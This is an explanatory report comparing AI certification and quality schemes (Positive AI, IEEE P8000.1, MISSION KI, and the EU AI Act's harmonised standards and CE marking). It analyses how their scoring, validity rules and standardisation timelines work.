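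Positive AI began as a project of four large companies: BCG GAMMA (part of the consultancy BCG), L'Oréal, the insurer Malakoff Humanis and the telecoms company Orange France. At its launch, Positive AI (2022) cited a BCG study in which 84% of companies said that responsible AI should be a priority but only 16% had a mature programme. The association initially prioritised fairness, transparency and human intervention in its framework. By January 2024, the framework had questions on AI governance and on each of the seven European requirements, as the association's president explained in Orange's *Artificial intelligence and ethics* (2024). Each question also points to tools companies can use to improve.

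An outside body audits the company's governance and AI models before the company gets the label. But the label applies to the company, and Motherbase's directory entry, *Positive AI*, describes it as certifying a "continuous improvement process". A customer who sees it therefore learns little about the particular system that will handle their insurance claim.

The founders also wrote the framework and, as users of AI, can presumably apply for the label themselves. An independent committee of three researchers advises the association on its framework and methods. One of them, Bertrand Braunschweig, was the scientific coordinator of Confiance.ai.

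| Scheme | What it assesses | Main headings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertifAIEd | A product (with a separate certification for people) | Transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias, privacy | A certification mark |
| VDE SPEC 90012 | A product | Transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, reliability | Five letters from A to G |
| Positive AI | A company | Governance and the seven European requirements | A label after an outside audit |

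These differences make the merger harder than combining three lists of questions. A company's answers about its governance can support a product's grade, but they can't replace evidence about the product itself.

### Six principles without a public scoring rule

Joint Specification V1.0 grades AI systems on six principles, which are six of the seven requirements in the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines. It omits accountability, which is odd because all three source schemes cover it. The partners may have spread accountability across the six principles, but the IEEE Standards Association did not explain the omission in its announcement.

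Like VDE's specification, this one uses grades instead of a pass mark. The partners do not appear to have published its text, so outsiders can't check how many grades there are, what earns each one, or whether a good result on one indicator can make up for a bad result on another. These details matter because under VDE's averaging, a hiring tool can get a C for fairness even if nobody has checked it for bias.

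It is also unclear which parts came from which scheme. The headings match Positive AI's framework and the grades resemble VDE's, while CertifAIEd had a network of trained assessors. MISSION KI, a German national initiative, has already used the specification to develop its own quality standard.

Jean-Philippe Faure, who led the project for IEEE, said that the specification addresses "the dependencies between the principles". VDE's scheme has no comparable step, since it calculates each value's grade separately. Good human oversight, for example, requires some transparency, because a loan officer cannot sensibly overrule a system if she can't see the reasons for its decisions. Principles can also conflict. A lender that deletes all data on ethnicity protects privacy but can no longer measure directly whether its system disadvantages an ethnic group.

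IEEE's public descriptions do not explain how the scoring deals with such cases. One possible rule would cap a system's oversight score at one point above its transparency score. On a scale from 0 to 4, a system that would otherwise get 4 for oversight but has only 1 for transparency would then get 2 for oversight.

The cap would stop a provider from getting full marks for oversight that cannot work in practice. But it would make the score harder to interpret, because a 2 could mean mediocre oversight of a transparent system or excellent oversight procedures for an opaque one. A label that adjusts for dependencies should therefore show the score before and after the adjustment.

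### From joint specification to draft standard

The partners gave the specification to IEEE, where a working group chaired by Faure is developing it into a formal standard as project P8000.1. An IEEE project needs an authorisation that sets its title and scope, and this project's scope has grown.

Under the scope authorised in September 2025, the IEEE Standards Association's *Standard for a Method to Assess the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence* was to define a method for grading key principles, with indicators for each. The examples given were transparency, accountability, privacy and fairness, which are nearly the same as CertifAIEd's four headings.

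The current authorisation dates from 4 June 2026. The IEEE Standards Association's *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess the Trustworthiness* now includes criteria as well as a method in its title. The new scope adds robustness, safety and human oversight to the examples. It also covers both individual components and complete systems, at several stages from development to operation.

According to the IEEE Standards Association's *News*, the working group had approved the first version of the draft on 22 April 2026, six weeks before the new authorisation. The draft probably went beyond the old scope. So far only the people who wrote the draft have accepted it, and it still has to pass a wider IEEE ballot. As of July 2026, IEEE listed P8000.1 as an active project and showed no ballot, so there was no finished standard yet for products to meet.

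According to the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE 8000 Working Group*, the method produces seven separate scores, one for each of the 2019 requirements. Accountability is included again, and the other six principles are the same as in 2024 except that "social" is now "societal". The return of accountability is welcome because the European guidelines put auditability and redress under this heading. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a system needs a way to challenge the decision, and the other six headings do not obviously cover that.

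IEEE wants the standard to support both a rating service and a certification programme. A rating service can just publish a system's scores. A certification programme also needs requirements, such as a minimum score of 3 for privacy in a medical product. Its owner must decide who may carry out assessments, how long a certificate lasts and which updates require a new assessment. The project's published scope does not settle these questions, so two programmes could use the same standard and still issue certificates of very different value.

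So far, the merger has added another scheme without replacing any of the old ones. VDE's current overview of its work on trustworthy AI lists SPEC 90012, MISSION KI and VDE's own AIQ seal, but not the joint specification. IEEE has extended CertifAIEd with a certification for AI products that children use (IEEE Standards Association, *Responsible AI for Children*, 2026).

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) sees the joint specification as progress towards measuring the benefits of AI, but questions whether companies have enough reason to adopt it and whether it is feasible at scale. The paper also rates ten governance instruments, including CertifAIEd, which it considers strong on measurement and assurance but only partly effective as a signal to the market. Only the Swiss Digital Trust Label got the top rating for market signalling. These ratings are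 best read as informed opinion, because they come from desk research and the paper's publisher, the Digital Trust Council, argues for independent certification. Still, the paper reasonably argues that buyers should be able to use the results of any such scheme to rank systems.

### When the same score means different things

P8000.1's statement of purpose makes such a ranking difficult because it allows assessors to use a selection of criteria "aligned with regional norms, legal systems, and cultural values". There are good reasons for this. Some countries restrict the collection of data on ethnicity, so a criterion that requires such data could force a company to choose between a bad score and breaking the law. A single worldwide list would also require somebody to decide for every society which kinds of unequal treatment matter most.

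But a label is useful only if the same score means the same thing on two products. Suppose two lenders have their loan-scoring systems assessed for fairness. The full list has four criteria, each worth 0 to 4 points, and the score is the average over the criteria the assessor selects. Lender A operates in a country that restricts data on ethnicity, so its assessor leaves out the comparison of ethnic groups. Lender B's country does not expect companies to consult the people affected, so its assessor leaves out consultation. The table also includes the points each system would have received on the criterion its assessor left out.

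| Fairness criterion | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Similar error rates for men and women | 4 | 3 |
| Similar error rates across ethnic groups | 0 (left out) | 4 |
| Accessible to disabled applicants | 3 | 2 |
| Consultation of the people affected | 2 | 3 (left out) |
| **Published score, from three criteria** | **3.0** | **3.0** |
| Average over all four criteria | 2.25 | 3.0 |
| Average over the two criteria both assessors used | 3.5 | 2.5 |

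Both labels show 3.0, and neither lender has cheated. Yet the error rates of lender A's system differ widely between ethnic groups, and its score does not reflect this. Across all four criteria, lender B's system is clearly better. A careful buyer who compares only the two criteria that both assessors used would conclude that lender A's system is better, because it leads on those by a full point.

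The problem gets worse if providers can choose their criteria after seeing the results. Suppose a system scores 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 on ten criteria, which average 2.3. If the provider drops the four lowest scores, the average rises to about 3.2 without any change to the system. Hauschke and Hildebrandt also allow assessors to skip indicators in the VDE scheme, but only if the indicators do not apply to the product, which is a much stricter condition than "cultural values".

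Whether buyers can compare systems therefore depends on who selects the criteria, which the statement of purpose does not specify. If a regulator or an industry body sets one list for every loan-scoring system in a country, buyers can compare the systems sold there, and only comparisons across borders become unreliable. If each provider or assessor makes its own selection, even rival products in the same country may not be comparable. A certification programme built on P8000.1 should therefore require fixed lists, which would allow for differences between countries without letting providers choose the easiest criteria.

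Disclosure could solve much of the remaining problem. Next to each score, the label should state which list of criteria was used, who chose it, and how many criteria from the full standard it omits. It should also state whether the assessor examined a component or the complete system, and whether the system was in development or in use. A linked page could then give the result for each criterion, its weight, and the reason for every omission, because a buyer will draw different conclusions if a criterion was omitted because it is illegal to measure in that country than if it was irrelevant to the product.

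The label could also show a range. Each lender's system earned nine points on three criteria, and the omitted criterion could score anything from 0 to 4, so each system's average over all four lies between 2.25 and 3.25. That range is less attractive than a single 3.0, but it correctly shows that the assessments do not establish which system is fairer.

Relying on full disclosure still means assuming that different assessors would give the same system the same points, so Papakonstantinou and colleagues call for periodic reviews of consistency between certifiers. Disclosure also can't supply a missing measurement. If lender A wants to sell its system in lender B's country, someone will have to test how the system treats different ethnic groups there.

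## The German quality standard for low-risk AI

On 26 November 2025, the partners in MISSION KI, a German government initiative, presented a quality standard for AI systems below the high-risk threshold of the EU's AI Act. The standard is voluntary, and the partners wrote it mainly for start-ups and other small companies. It grades systems with letters, as VDE SPEC 90012 does. Unlike that specification, it also sets minimum grades that depend on the system's use and defines when a result stops being valid.

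### From a planned seal to a test report

acatech's *Mission KI* (2023) described the original plan, in which six partners would develop quality standards, try them out and then define a voluntary seal. acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, ran the initiative. The partners were VDE, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, the consultancy PwC Germany, TÜV AI Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub, and CertifAI. According to PwC Germany's *Responsible AI*, CertifAI is a certification body that PwC Germany founded with the inspection company DEKRA and the City of Hamburg.

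Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) explains that the partners wanted a seal because the AI Act regulates high-risk systems in detail but imposes little more than a transparency duty on the rest. A seal could set minimum requirements for those other systems and reassure the people and companies using them.

The federal government gave MISSION KI 32 million euros. The standard accounts for only part of this sum, because the initiative also worked on data sharing, supported start-up founders and set up AI centres in Berlin and Kaiserslautern.

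A year later, MISSION KI staff presented their plans at a workshop of DKE, the standards commission that VDE runs. Their slides, in DKE's *SMART Standards für skalierbare KI-Prüfung* (2024), describe a voluntary "minimum standard" and don't mention a seal. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) lists what the partners delivered: the standard, an online portal that guides companies through the assessment, and the resulting test report.

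None of these announcements explains the change. One practical obstacle is that a seal needs an organisation to license it, follow up complaints and withdraw it from products that no longer qualify. The OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in its catalogue of AI tools, contains the fullest public summary of the standard. It states that MISSION KI ended in December 2025, a month after the launch, and does not name a successor to maintain the standard.

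Buyers could easily miss that the minimum standard has no seal, because Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* still describes it under the heading "Voluntary AI quality label". Companies that want a seal can get one elsewhere, for example from TÜV SÜD, which offers a test mark for low-risk AI such as mobile robots that coordinate their routes inside a factory.

### Three sources and six dimensions

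The checks draw on three earlier catalogues. VDE SPEC 90012 supplied the VCIO structure.

The Fraunhofer IAIS assessment catalogue, by Becker, Cremers and colleagues (2023), begins with a protection needs analysis. This idea comes from IT-Grundschutz, the information security method of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). For each dimension, such as fairness, the assessor rates the need for protection as low, medium or high, and skips the dimensions where it is low. The need can never be rated low for reliability, so the assessor always examines that dimension.

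The BSI also wrote the remaining source, AIC4, a 2021 catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services. Meyer-Vitali (2025), in *AI Act / KI-VO und Standardisierung*, counts it among the important references for testing AI. Auditors can use AIC4 to report either on the design of a provider's controls on one date or on how well the controls worked over a period. A MISSION KI assessment, by contrast, covers one version of a system and does not require an outside auditor.

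The table shows the six dimensions and their 15 criteria, as the OECD lists them.

| Quality dimension | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Performance and robustness; fallback plans and general safety |
| AI-specific cybersecurity | Resistance to AI-specific attacks |
| Data quality, protection and governance | Data quality and integrity; protection of personal data; protection of proprietary data; data access |
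| Non-discrimination | Avoidance of unjustified bias; accessibility; stakeholder participation |
| Transparency | Traceability and documentation; explainability; external communication |
| Human oversight and control | Human capacity to act; human supervision |

The standard has no dimension for accountability or for societal and environmental well-being, two of the EU expert group's seven requirements. One benefit of leaving out the environment is that renewable electricity cannot improve a fairness grade, which it can under VDE's specification. But no criterion explicitly covers redress for people a system has harmed.

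### Deciding how much protection a use needs

An assessment starts with a description of the system's purpose, main components, interfaces and operating context. Suppose a regional grid operator has an AI system that proposes how to distribute power across its lines, and an engineer approves each proposal. Power distribution is one of the OECD entry's examples, but the details and grades that follow are invented. The system must not be a safety component of the grid, because the AI Act would then treat it as high-risk.

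The next step is the protection needs analysis, which VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes as a risk analysis of the damage or disadvantages that could arise if the system does not work as intended. The company rates the need for each requirement as high, moderate or low. Under certain conditions, it may also mark a whole dimension or single criteria as not applicable, but it may not do this for reliability.

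According to the OECD entry, non-discrimination plays a minor role in power distribution because the decisions depend on technical parameters. Transparency matters most, since operators and regulators need to check why the system distributed power as it did. The priorities would be almost the reverse for a town hall's chatbot, because people with poor eyesight or limited German must be able to use it, but few of them need to know why it chose a particular phrase.

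This step takes the place of the risk matrix that VDE dropped, and is more precise because the matrix put a whole system into a single class. A system can now have a high need for transparency and a low need for accessibility, so a small company can focus its effort where failure would do the most harm.

The provider decides how strict its own assessment will be, which is a weakness. A provider that expects a B for explainability has an incentive to rate the need for it as only moderate. The conditions for marking something as not applicable limit this, but someone still has to judge how serious a possible harm is.

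An honest company can also get the analysis wrong. Suppose the power system favours newer lines because they lose less electricity, and the older lines serve poorer districts. Those districts might then have more interruptions, even though the system uses only technical parameters. If the operator has already marked non-discrimination as not applicable, nobody will measure the difference. An outside reviewer should therefore look at the excluded criteria first.

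VDE's description of the analysis also focuses on malfunctions, but some harm comes from systems that work as intended. For example, an online shop's recommendation system could be very good at persuading people to buy things they later regret.

### Grades and evidence

The company then grades the system on each observable. A is the highest grade, and D means the system does not meet the requirement. The grades depend on which analyses the company has carried out, which measures it has put in place and, where relevant, whether it has explicitly accepted the remaining risk. For explainability, an A might require the grid operator to find out which explanations its engineers need, build them into the system and test whether they help. An operator that skipped the test might get a B.

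The procedure encourages companies to support their grades with documents and technical tests. An open-source portal stores the documentation and gives access to testing tools. A robustness grade is much more informative if the company has tested the system with faulty meter readings than if it has only written a policy on them. Because tests are not always compulsory, a report should state which grades are based on measurements.

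The 2024 workshop slides describe a more ambitious plan. Standards would contain requirements that computers can read, and a testing platform would compare them with measurements of the model. A company could then repeat the tests cheaply each time it retrained the system. The slides also list obstacles. Somebody has to write each requirement clearly enough to measure, and the platform has to combine automatic tests, such as counting wrong forecasts, with checks that nobody can automate, such as asking engineers whether they understand an explanation.

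### When a B is a failure

A system passes if its grades reach the minimum for the protection needs that the company identified. The OECD entry gives one of these minimums, an A for a high need. For the example, we assume that a moderate need requires at least a B and a low need at least a C.

| Criterion | Need of the power system | Minimum grade | Grade earned | Need of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
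| Performance and robustness | High | A | A | Moderate |
| Traceability and documentation | High | A | A | Moderate |
| Explainability | High | A | B | Low |
| External communication | Low | C | A | High |
| Human supervision | Moderate | B | B | Low |
| Accessibility | Not applicable | None | None | High |

The power system fails because of its B for explainability. The chatbot would pass that criterion with a B or even a C, but it would fail with a B for accessibility, a criterion on which the power system would not be graded.

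This assumes that the system has to pass on every criterion. The OECD entry's description of the November 2025 edition applies the minimum to each criterion, but an undated text further down the entry applies it to each of the six values as a whole. The rule for each criterion is very probably the current one, because the undated text still calls the scheme a "minimum standard", as MISSION KI did in 2024.

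The difference can decide the result. The power system's three grades for transparency are A, B and A. If A counts as 0 points and B as 1, as in VDE's specification, they average 0.33, which rounds to an A. The system would therefore pass on transparency under the rule for whole values. Its excellent external communication, which is little needed, would help make up for weak explanations, where the need is high. Testing each criterion separately prevents strong grades from offsetting weak ones.

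Averaging could still hide a weakness within a criterion. The OECD entry refers to an "aggregated rating" for each criterion but does not give the aggregation rule. A system with grades of A, A, A and B on four explainability indicators would pass if the grades were averaged and rounded to an A, but fail if the lowest grade counted. A buyer who relies on a pass for a high need should therefore ask for each indicator's grade.

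### What a pass tells a buyer

The overall result is a plausibility check. A pass means that the company's documented measures appear appropriate for the needs it identified. The check does not quantify the remaining risk, so the grid operator's report would not have to estimate how often the system proposes an overloaded line or how much damage that could do.

That modest claim is probably appropriate for a small company's self-assessment. The older part of the OECD entry goes further, describing a successful test as confirmation that the application meets the necessary quality standards. Buyers should rely on the weaker claim. Those who need an error rate have to ask for a separate test under the conditions in which they will use the system.

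VDE expects the standard to help public buyers compare products and to help providers document their products' quality in tenders. The grades may well help, but a pass can mislead buyers. Suppose two companies offer a town hall nearly identical chatbots, and both chatbots get a B for accessibility. One company rated the need for accessibility as moderate, so its chatbot passes, while the other rated it as high, perhaps because it thought more carefully about blind residents, so its chatbot fails. A town hall that accepts only chatbots with a pass would reject the one from the company that may have been more careful.

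The town hall can avoid this by doing the protection needs analysis itself and publishing the results in the tender. It knows more about its residents than the providers do. Every bidder would then have to meet the same minimum grades, and providers would no longer be tempted to understate the needs. Companies that have already been through an assessment would have some extra work, but they could reuse much of their evidence.

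### Outside validation and VDE's service

Internal or external assessors can carry out the evaluation, and outside validation is optional. A company that assesses its own system and publishes a pass is therefore making what ISO/IEC calls a declaration. A report that uses the standard's template could look much the same whether or not anyone outside the company has checked it, so buyers need to see who did the assessment.

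In February 2026, VDE began advertising help with the procedure. The service starts with a workshop, where VDE explains the standard, analyses the customer's use case and prepares the protection needs analysis and the quality assessment. VDE and the customer then take turns working on the assessment and finally document the results together. The customer gets a report to show to its own customers.

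VDE's advice could be very useful to a start-up without a compliance department. VDE helped write the standard, and an experienced adviser may notice a missing test or an unrealistic rating. But the service is closer to consulting than to certification, because an adviser who has helped prepare an assessment is no longer well placed to judge it impartially. VDE is also famous in Germany for its safety mark on electrical goods, so the report should clearly describe what VDE did, or customers might mistake it for a certificate.

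### Three ways for a result to lapse

A result applies only to the version of the system that the assessor examined. It becomes invalid if the intended purpose changes, external conditions change materially, or someone significantly modifies the system. Tying validity to events suits AI better than a fixed expiry date alone.

The difficulty is that somebody has to notice the event, and it will often be someone other than the company that holds the report.

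A change of purpose usually starts with the user. During a shortage, the grid operator might begin using its system to decide which districts lose power first. The software would be the same, but non-discrimination would become very important, and the AI Act might classify the new use as high-risk. The operator's staff would know about the change but may never have read the report, and the developer, who has read it, may not hear of the new use. A contract could solve this by requiring the operator to tell the developer about new uses.

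Drift can occur without anyone deciding to change anything, and without anyone noticing. If thousands of households install solar panels and buy electric cars, patterns of supply and demand will diverge from the data the developer used to train and test the system. The engineers might notice that they are rejecting more proposals, but only regular measurements would show whether accuracy has fallen. Someone must also decide in advance how large a fall counts as material, because otherwise it will be tempting to delay a response.

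The MISSION KI standard includes guidance on monitoring validity. TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), which sets out the public requirements for another German mark, is firmer because it requires the company to monitor relevant aspects of performance in operation, log relevant system events in a structured way and keep the logs for an appropriate period. These duties leave evidence that an outsider can check later, but they do not guarantee that anyone will act on a decline in performance.

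Modifications are easiest for the developer to notice because it normally makes them, but a system built on another company's model is an exception. The town hall's chatbot might send every question to a large model whose supplier updates it without much notice, so the chatbot's answers could change even if the chatbot company's own code stays the same. Even a developer that knows about every update has to decide which ones are significant, and it must pay for a new assessment if one is. It would be better for the first report to list some changes that always require a new assessment, such as any retraining or any change of the underlying model.

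Neither VDE nor the OECD describes a public register of valid results or a body that can withdraw a result. An outdated report can therefore stay on a company's website until the company removes it. Buyers can partly protect themselves by checking that the version number in the report matches the product on offer and by asking what has changed since the assessment.

### Trials and uptake

The most detailed public account of trials comes from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which works on testing methods for the initiative in Kaiserslautern. DFKI's *TrustifAI* names five uses in medicine and healthcare:

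- detecting skin cancer in images
- identifying risks before intubation from video
- supporting decisions on tumour treatment
- forecasting demand for ambulances
- training psychotherapists

DFKI does not report any grades, failures or working hours from these trials.

They also fit poorly with the finished standard, which is for low-risk AI. DFKI describes its methods as particularly relevant to high-risk applications, and a tool that detects skin cancer is likely to count as high-risk under the AI Act. Even a successful trial with a hospital and a research institute would not show that a start-up with six employees can assess its chatbot at a reasonable cost.

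There is little evidence of the standard's use since its launch. The MISSION KI entry in the OECD catalogue has a space for examples of the standard in practice, but none are listed. VDE offers a free 30-minute consultation but does not publish the price of the full service, how many hours it takes or how many customers it has. A small company can try the open-source portal before deciding whether to use the standard, but it will have to estimate the cost itself.

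## The European standards behind the AI Act and the CE mark

The MISSION KI standard is for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. The provider of a high-risk system must meet legal requirements and put the CE mark on the product before selling it in the EU. For example, software that ranks job applicants will need the mark, but a town hall's chatbot normally won't.

### From a legal requirement to a mark

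Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set the requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system. Many of these requirements are broadly worded. For example, a hiring tool must be appropriately accurate, but Article 15 gives no maximum error rate.

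EU product law has left such details to standards since 1985. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, the European standards bodies write it, and the Commission assesses it. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that follow a cited standard have a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat them as complying with the matching legal requirement unless evidence shows otherwise.

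According to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, Article 40 limits the presumption of conformity to those requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the cited standard covers. A company that follows a standard on logging would still have to show separately that people can oversee its hiring tool. The standards are voluntary, so the company could ignore them, but it would then have to justify its own solution to every requirement.

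After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which can be digital if the product is only software.

High-risk AI systems do not have to meet these requirements yet. Most were due to do so from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. Its preamble mentions that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates:

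- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices

Until then, a CE mark on a medical device that contains AI refers to the rules for medical devices, not the AI Act. Under the 2024 text of Article 111, most systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the new requirements only if their design changes significantly. Buyers may therefore find both marked and unmarked hiring tools on the market for years.

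### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43, as adopted in 2024, sets a different procedure for each type of high-risk system.

| Type of system | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | Face recognition at a distance | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards and chooses to assess the system itself |
| All other systems in Annex III | Hiring, credit scoring, marking exams | The provider |
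| AI in products under EU safety law | Medical devices | Normally the notified body that already assesses the product |

A notified body is an independent assessor designated by a national authority. BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification, outlines the assessor's work on regulated products in its *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026). The assessor reviews the technical documentation, verifies the AI models and datasets, and assesses and then monitors the provider's quality management system.

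The provider of a hiring tool carries out its own assessment, without a notified body, before putting the tool on sale. It checks its quality system and compares its documentation with the legal requirements. In ISO/IEC's terms, the result is a declaration, not a certification. The CE mark is the same in both cases, but buyers can tell them apart because a notified body's identification number appears next to the mark only if that body was responsible for the assessment.

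Self-assessment for such sensitive uses is hard to defend in principle, since rejected applicants can't easily check the provider's work. The practical case for it is stronger. The Omnibus mentions delays in setting up conformity assessment at national level, so requiring an outside assessor for every hiring tool could have produced a long queue.

Providers of biometric systems can choose self-assessment only if they have harmonised standards to follow. If the relevant standards are still not in the Official Journal in December 2027, these providers will need a notified body, but nothing will change for providers of hiring tools.

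The Omnibus has also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", a category that can make an AI system high-risk. The system's intended purpose must now be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only improves efficiency, performance or convenience does not count, even if it is part of a regulated product. The provider determines the intended purpose, so it has some influence over whether the high-risk rules apply. But its advertising and sales material count as evidence of that purpose, so it cannot easily market a system as preventing accidents while telling the authorities that it only saves electricity.

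### When a change requires a new assessment

A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on logging, repeats the Act's definition almost word for word. A change is substantial if it happens after the system goes on sale, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

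If a provider retrains its hiring tool every three months and described this procedure in the original assessment, the retraining is a planned change and does not require a new assessment. The provider does need a new assessment if it unexpectedly replaces the underlying language model and the tool no longer meets the accuracy requirement. Using the tool to choose which employees to dismiss would be a change of purpose, even if the software stayed the same.

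The exception for planned changes makes sense, because a system that learns continuously would otherwise need continuous reassessment. But it also gives providers an incentive to use the first assessment to describe future updates in broad, vague terms, because they will then rarely need a second one. For most Annex III systems, no outsider reviews that description in advance.

Drift is a bigger gap. If the hiring tool becomes less accurate because the labour market changes, this is not a substantial modification, because nobody has changed the system. The MISSION KI standard is stricter on this point: its results are no longer valid after a material change in external conditions. The AI Act instead relies on the provider to monitor the system after sale and correct it when it no longer meets the requirements, and the CE mark stays on the product in the meantime.

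The draft logging standard would make such problems easier to detect. It requires high-risk systems to automatically record events throughout their life, such as changes in prediction accuracy. Some of these events should indicate possible substantial modifications. The logs should also allow an authority to check whether the system in use still matches the version that went on sale and still serves its intended purpose. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. If someone reads the logs, a hospital or an employer could use them to challenge an outdated mark.

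### Why Europe is writing its own standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. JTC 21 has written its drafts on risk management and trustworthiness as separate European standards instead of developing them jointly with ISO/IEC, although relying on international work could have saved time. The ISO/IEC committee on AI had published 44 standards by July 2026 and JTC 21 had published 18, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

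The main difficulty is the meaning of risk. The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, could satisfy Article 17, and found it unsuitable because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ from the Act's. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the European draft, deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and is explicitly not meant for "managing risk faced by organizations". For example, a company that sells a hiring tool risks being sued, but the Act is concerned with the risk that the tool will reject qualified applicants, whether or not they sue.

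The separation is only partial. The logging draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international document on the same subject, and JTC 21's remit includes adopting international standards where they fit.

The table matches the projects on Luxembourg's list to the articles of the Act by subject. The letters "prEN" mark a draft European standard.

| Article | Matching project | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to public enquiry in May 2026 |
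| 10, data | prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18283 on bias | In development in July 2026 |
| 11, technical documentation | No separate project listed | None |
| 12, logs | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| 13, transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July 2026 |
| 14, human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, prEN 18281 on computer vision | In development in July 2026 |
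| 17, quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited in October 2026 |

The three parts of prEN 18229 form the trustworthiness framework. JTC 21 had planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in Part 1, and the risk management draft still refers to Part 1 by that title. By the time Part 1 went to enquiry, it covered only logging; transparency and human oversight had become Parts 2 and 3.

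The split lets the logging standard go ahead without waiting for the other two. But human oversight depends on transparency, so JTC 21 will have to make sure the separate parts fit together.

Luxembourg's list, which includes only major projects, has no general standard for accuracy and robustness. This may be the most important gap for buyers, because Article 15, which covers accuracy and robustness, most closely concerns whether a system works.

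### Missed deadlines and a shortcut

The logging draft was due to reach public enquiry by 12 February 2025, but JTC 21 sent it out on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late. The quality management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2026), was due on 10 September 2025 and went to enquiry on 30 October, about seven weeks late.

The quality of the drafts caused some of the delay. In February 2025, about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all of them and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

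CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that the two organisations' technical boards agreed on in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments on each draft before the public enquiry. If the enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote that normally follows. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

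Skipping the vote has a drawback, because JTC 21 would address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. Suppose a trade union points out during the enquiry that a draft on human oversight leaves out the time pressure on recruiters. If the national bodies approve the draft anyway, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard with that flaw, and providers could rely on it as soon as the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. However, CEN and CENELEC promise to start work on the next version immediately after publication, and the Commission can still refuse to cite a deficient standard.

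The new deadlines leave little room for further delays. EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the start of the enquiry to adoption, and another three months to citation. The public catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging draft, well after the target. If citation again takes three months, the logging standard will gain legal effect around the start of September 2027. Providers of hiring tools would then have three months to adapt before the requirements apply. The parts on transparency and human oversight may come even later.

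As a fallback, Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which would also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but was considering guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help providers understand their duties but would not give them the same legal protection.

### The first standard with legal effect

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and it took legal effect on 14 October, after a Commission decision cited it in the Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* describes it as the first harmonised standard for the quality management of high-risk AI. The Journal does not appear to cite any other standard for the AI Act yet.

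EN 18286 sets requirements for how a provider defines, runs and maintains its quality management system. It can help show that a company has procedures for testing its hiring tool, but not that the tool passed the tests. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything," which overstates what the standard can do alone. The presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15, which concern the system itself, has to wait for the other standards.

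The EN 18286 certificates advertised to buyers are not CE marks, though BSI presents certification as one possible route to presumed conformity.

The Commission may be less willing to accept the remaining drafts. Its checklist for harmonised standards requires clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and reproducible tests that show compliance objectively. Requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet that last criterion, but this is justifiable because Article 17 itself places the duty on the provider. The same justification would not apply to a standard for accuracy or human oversight.

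### Who decides which risks are acceptable

The risk management draft describes a procedure that is common in product safety. The provider first decides which risks it will accept. It then identifies hazards in the intended use and in foreseeable misuse, and estimates each risk from the probability and severity of harm. It reduces the risks, checks each remaining risk against its criteria, and judges whether the overall remaining risk is acceptable. After the system goes on sale, the provider collects information and repeats the process when necessary.

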